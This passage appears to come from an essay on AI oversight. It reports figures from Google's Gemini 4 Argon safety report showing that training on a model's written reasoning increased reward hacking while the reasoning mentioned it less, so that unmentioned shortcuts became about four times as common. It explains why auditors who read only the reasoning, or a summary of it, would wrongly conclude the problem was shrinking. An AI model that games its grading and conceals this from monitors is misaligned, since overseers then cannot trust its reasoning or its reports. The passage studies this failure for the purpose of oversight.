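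Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, published in October 2026, gives figures on how training can make a model more likely to take reward hacks without mentioning them. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn a good grade during training without properly doing the task. In a run where training acted directly on the model's written reasoning, the share of reward hacks it didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. Cheng (2026) quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

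Over the same period, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the figures for every 100 shortcuts at the start would be as follows.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
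| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On these figures, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common. An auditor who counted only the shortcuts the model mentioned would have seen a fall of about 10%, and one who searched for words about hacking would have seen a fall of 61%. Both would have concluded that training was reducing the problem, when it was making it worse.

There is fairly good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the change. In a comparable run where training had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. But the main result and the comparison each come from a single run, and the main run was small and Google did not use it for any released model. The exact percentages may not carry over to other models.

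A distinctive summary would not have solved the problem. If an auditor had used LOT to compare traces from the start and end of this run, it might well have listed "discusses ways to game the grading" as a trait of the earlier version. That would be true, and the auditor could easily take it as a sign of progress. An auditor who sees only the reasoning, or a summary of it, cannot find the unmentioned shortcuts, because finding them requires checking the solutions.
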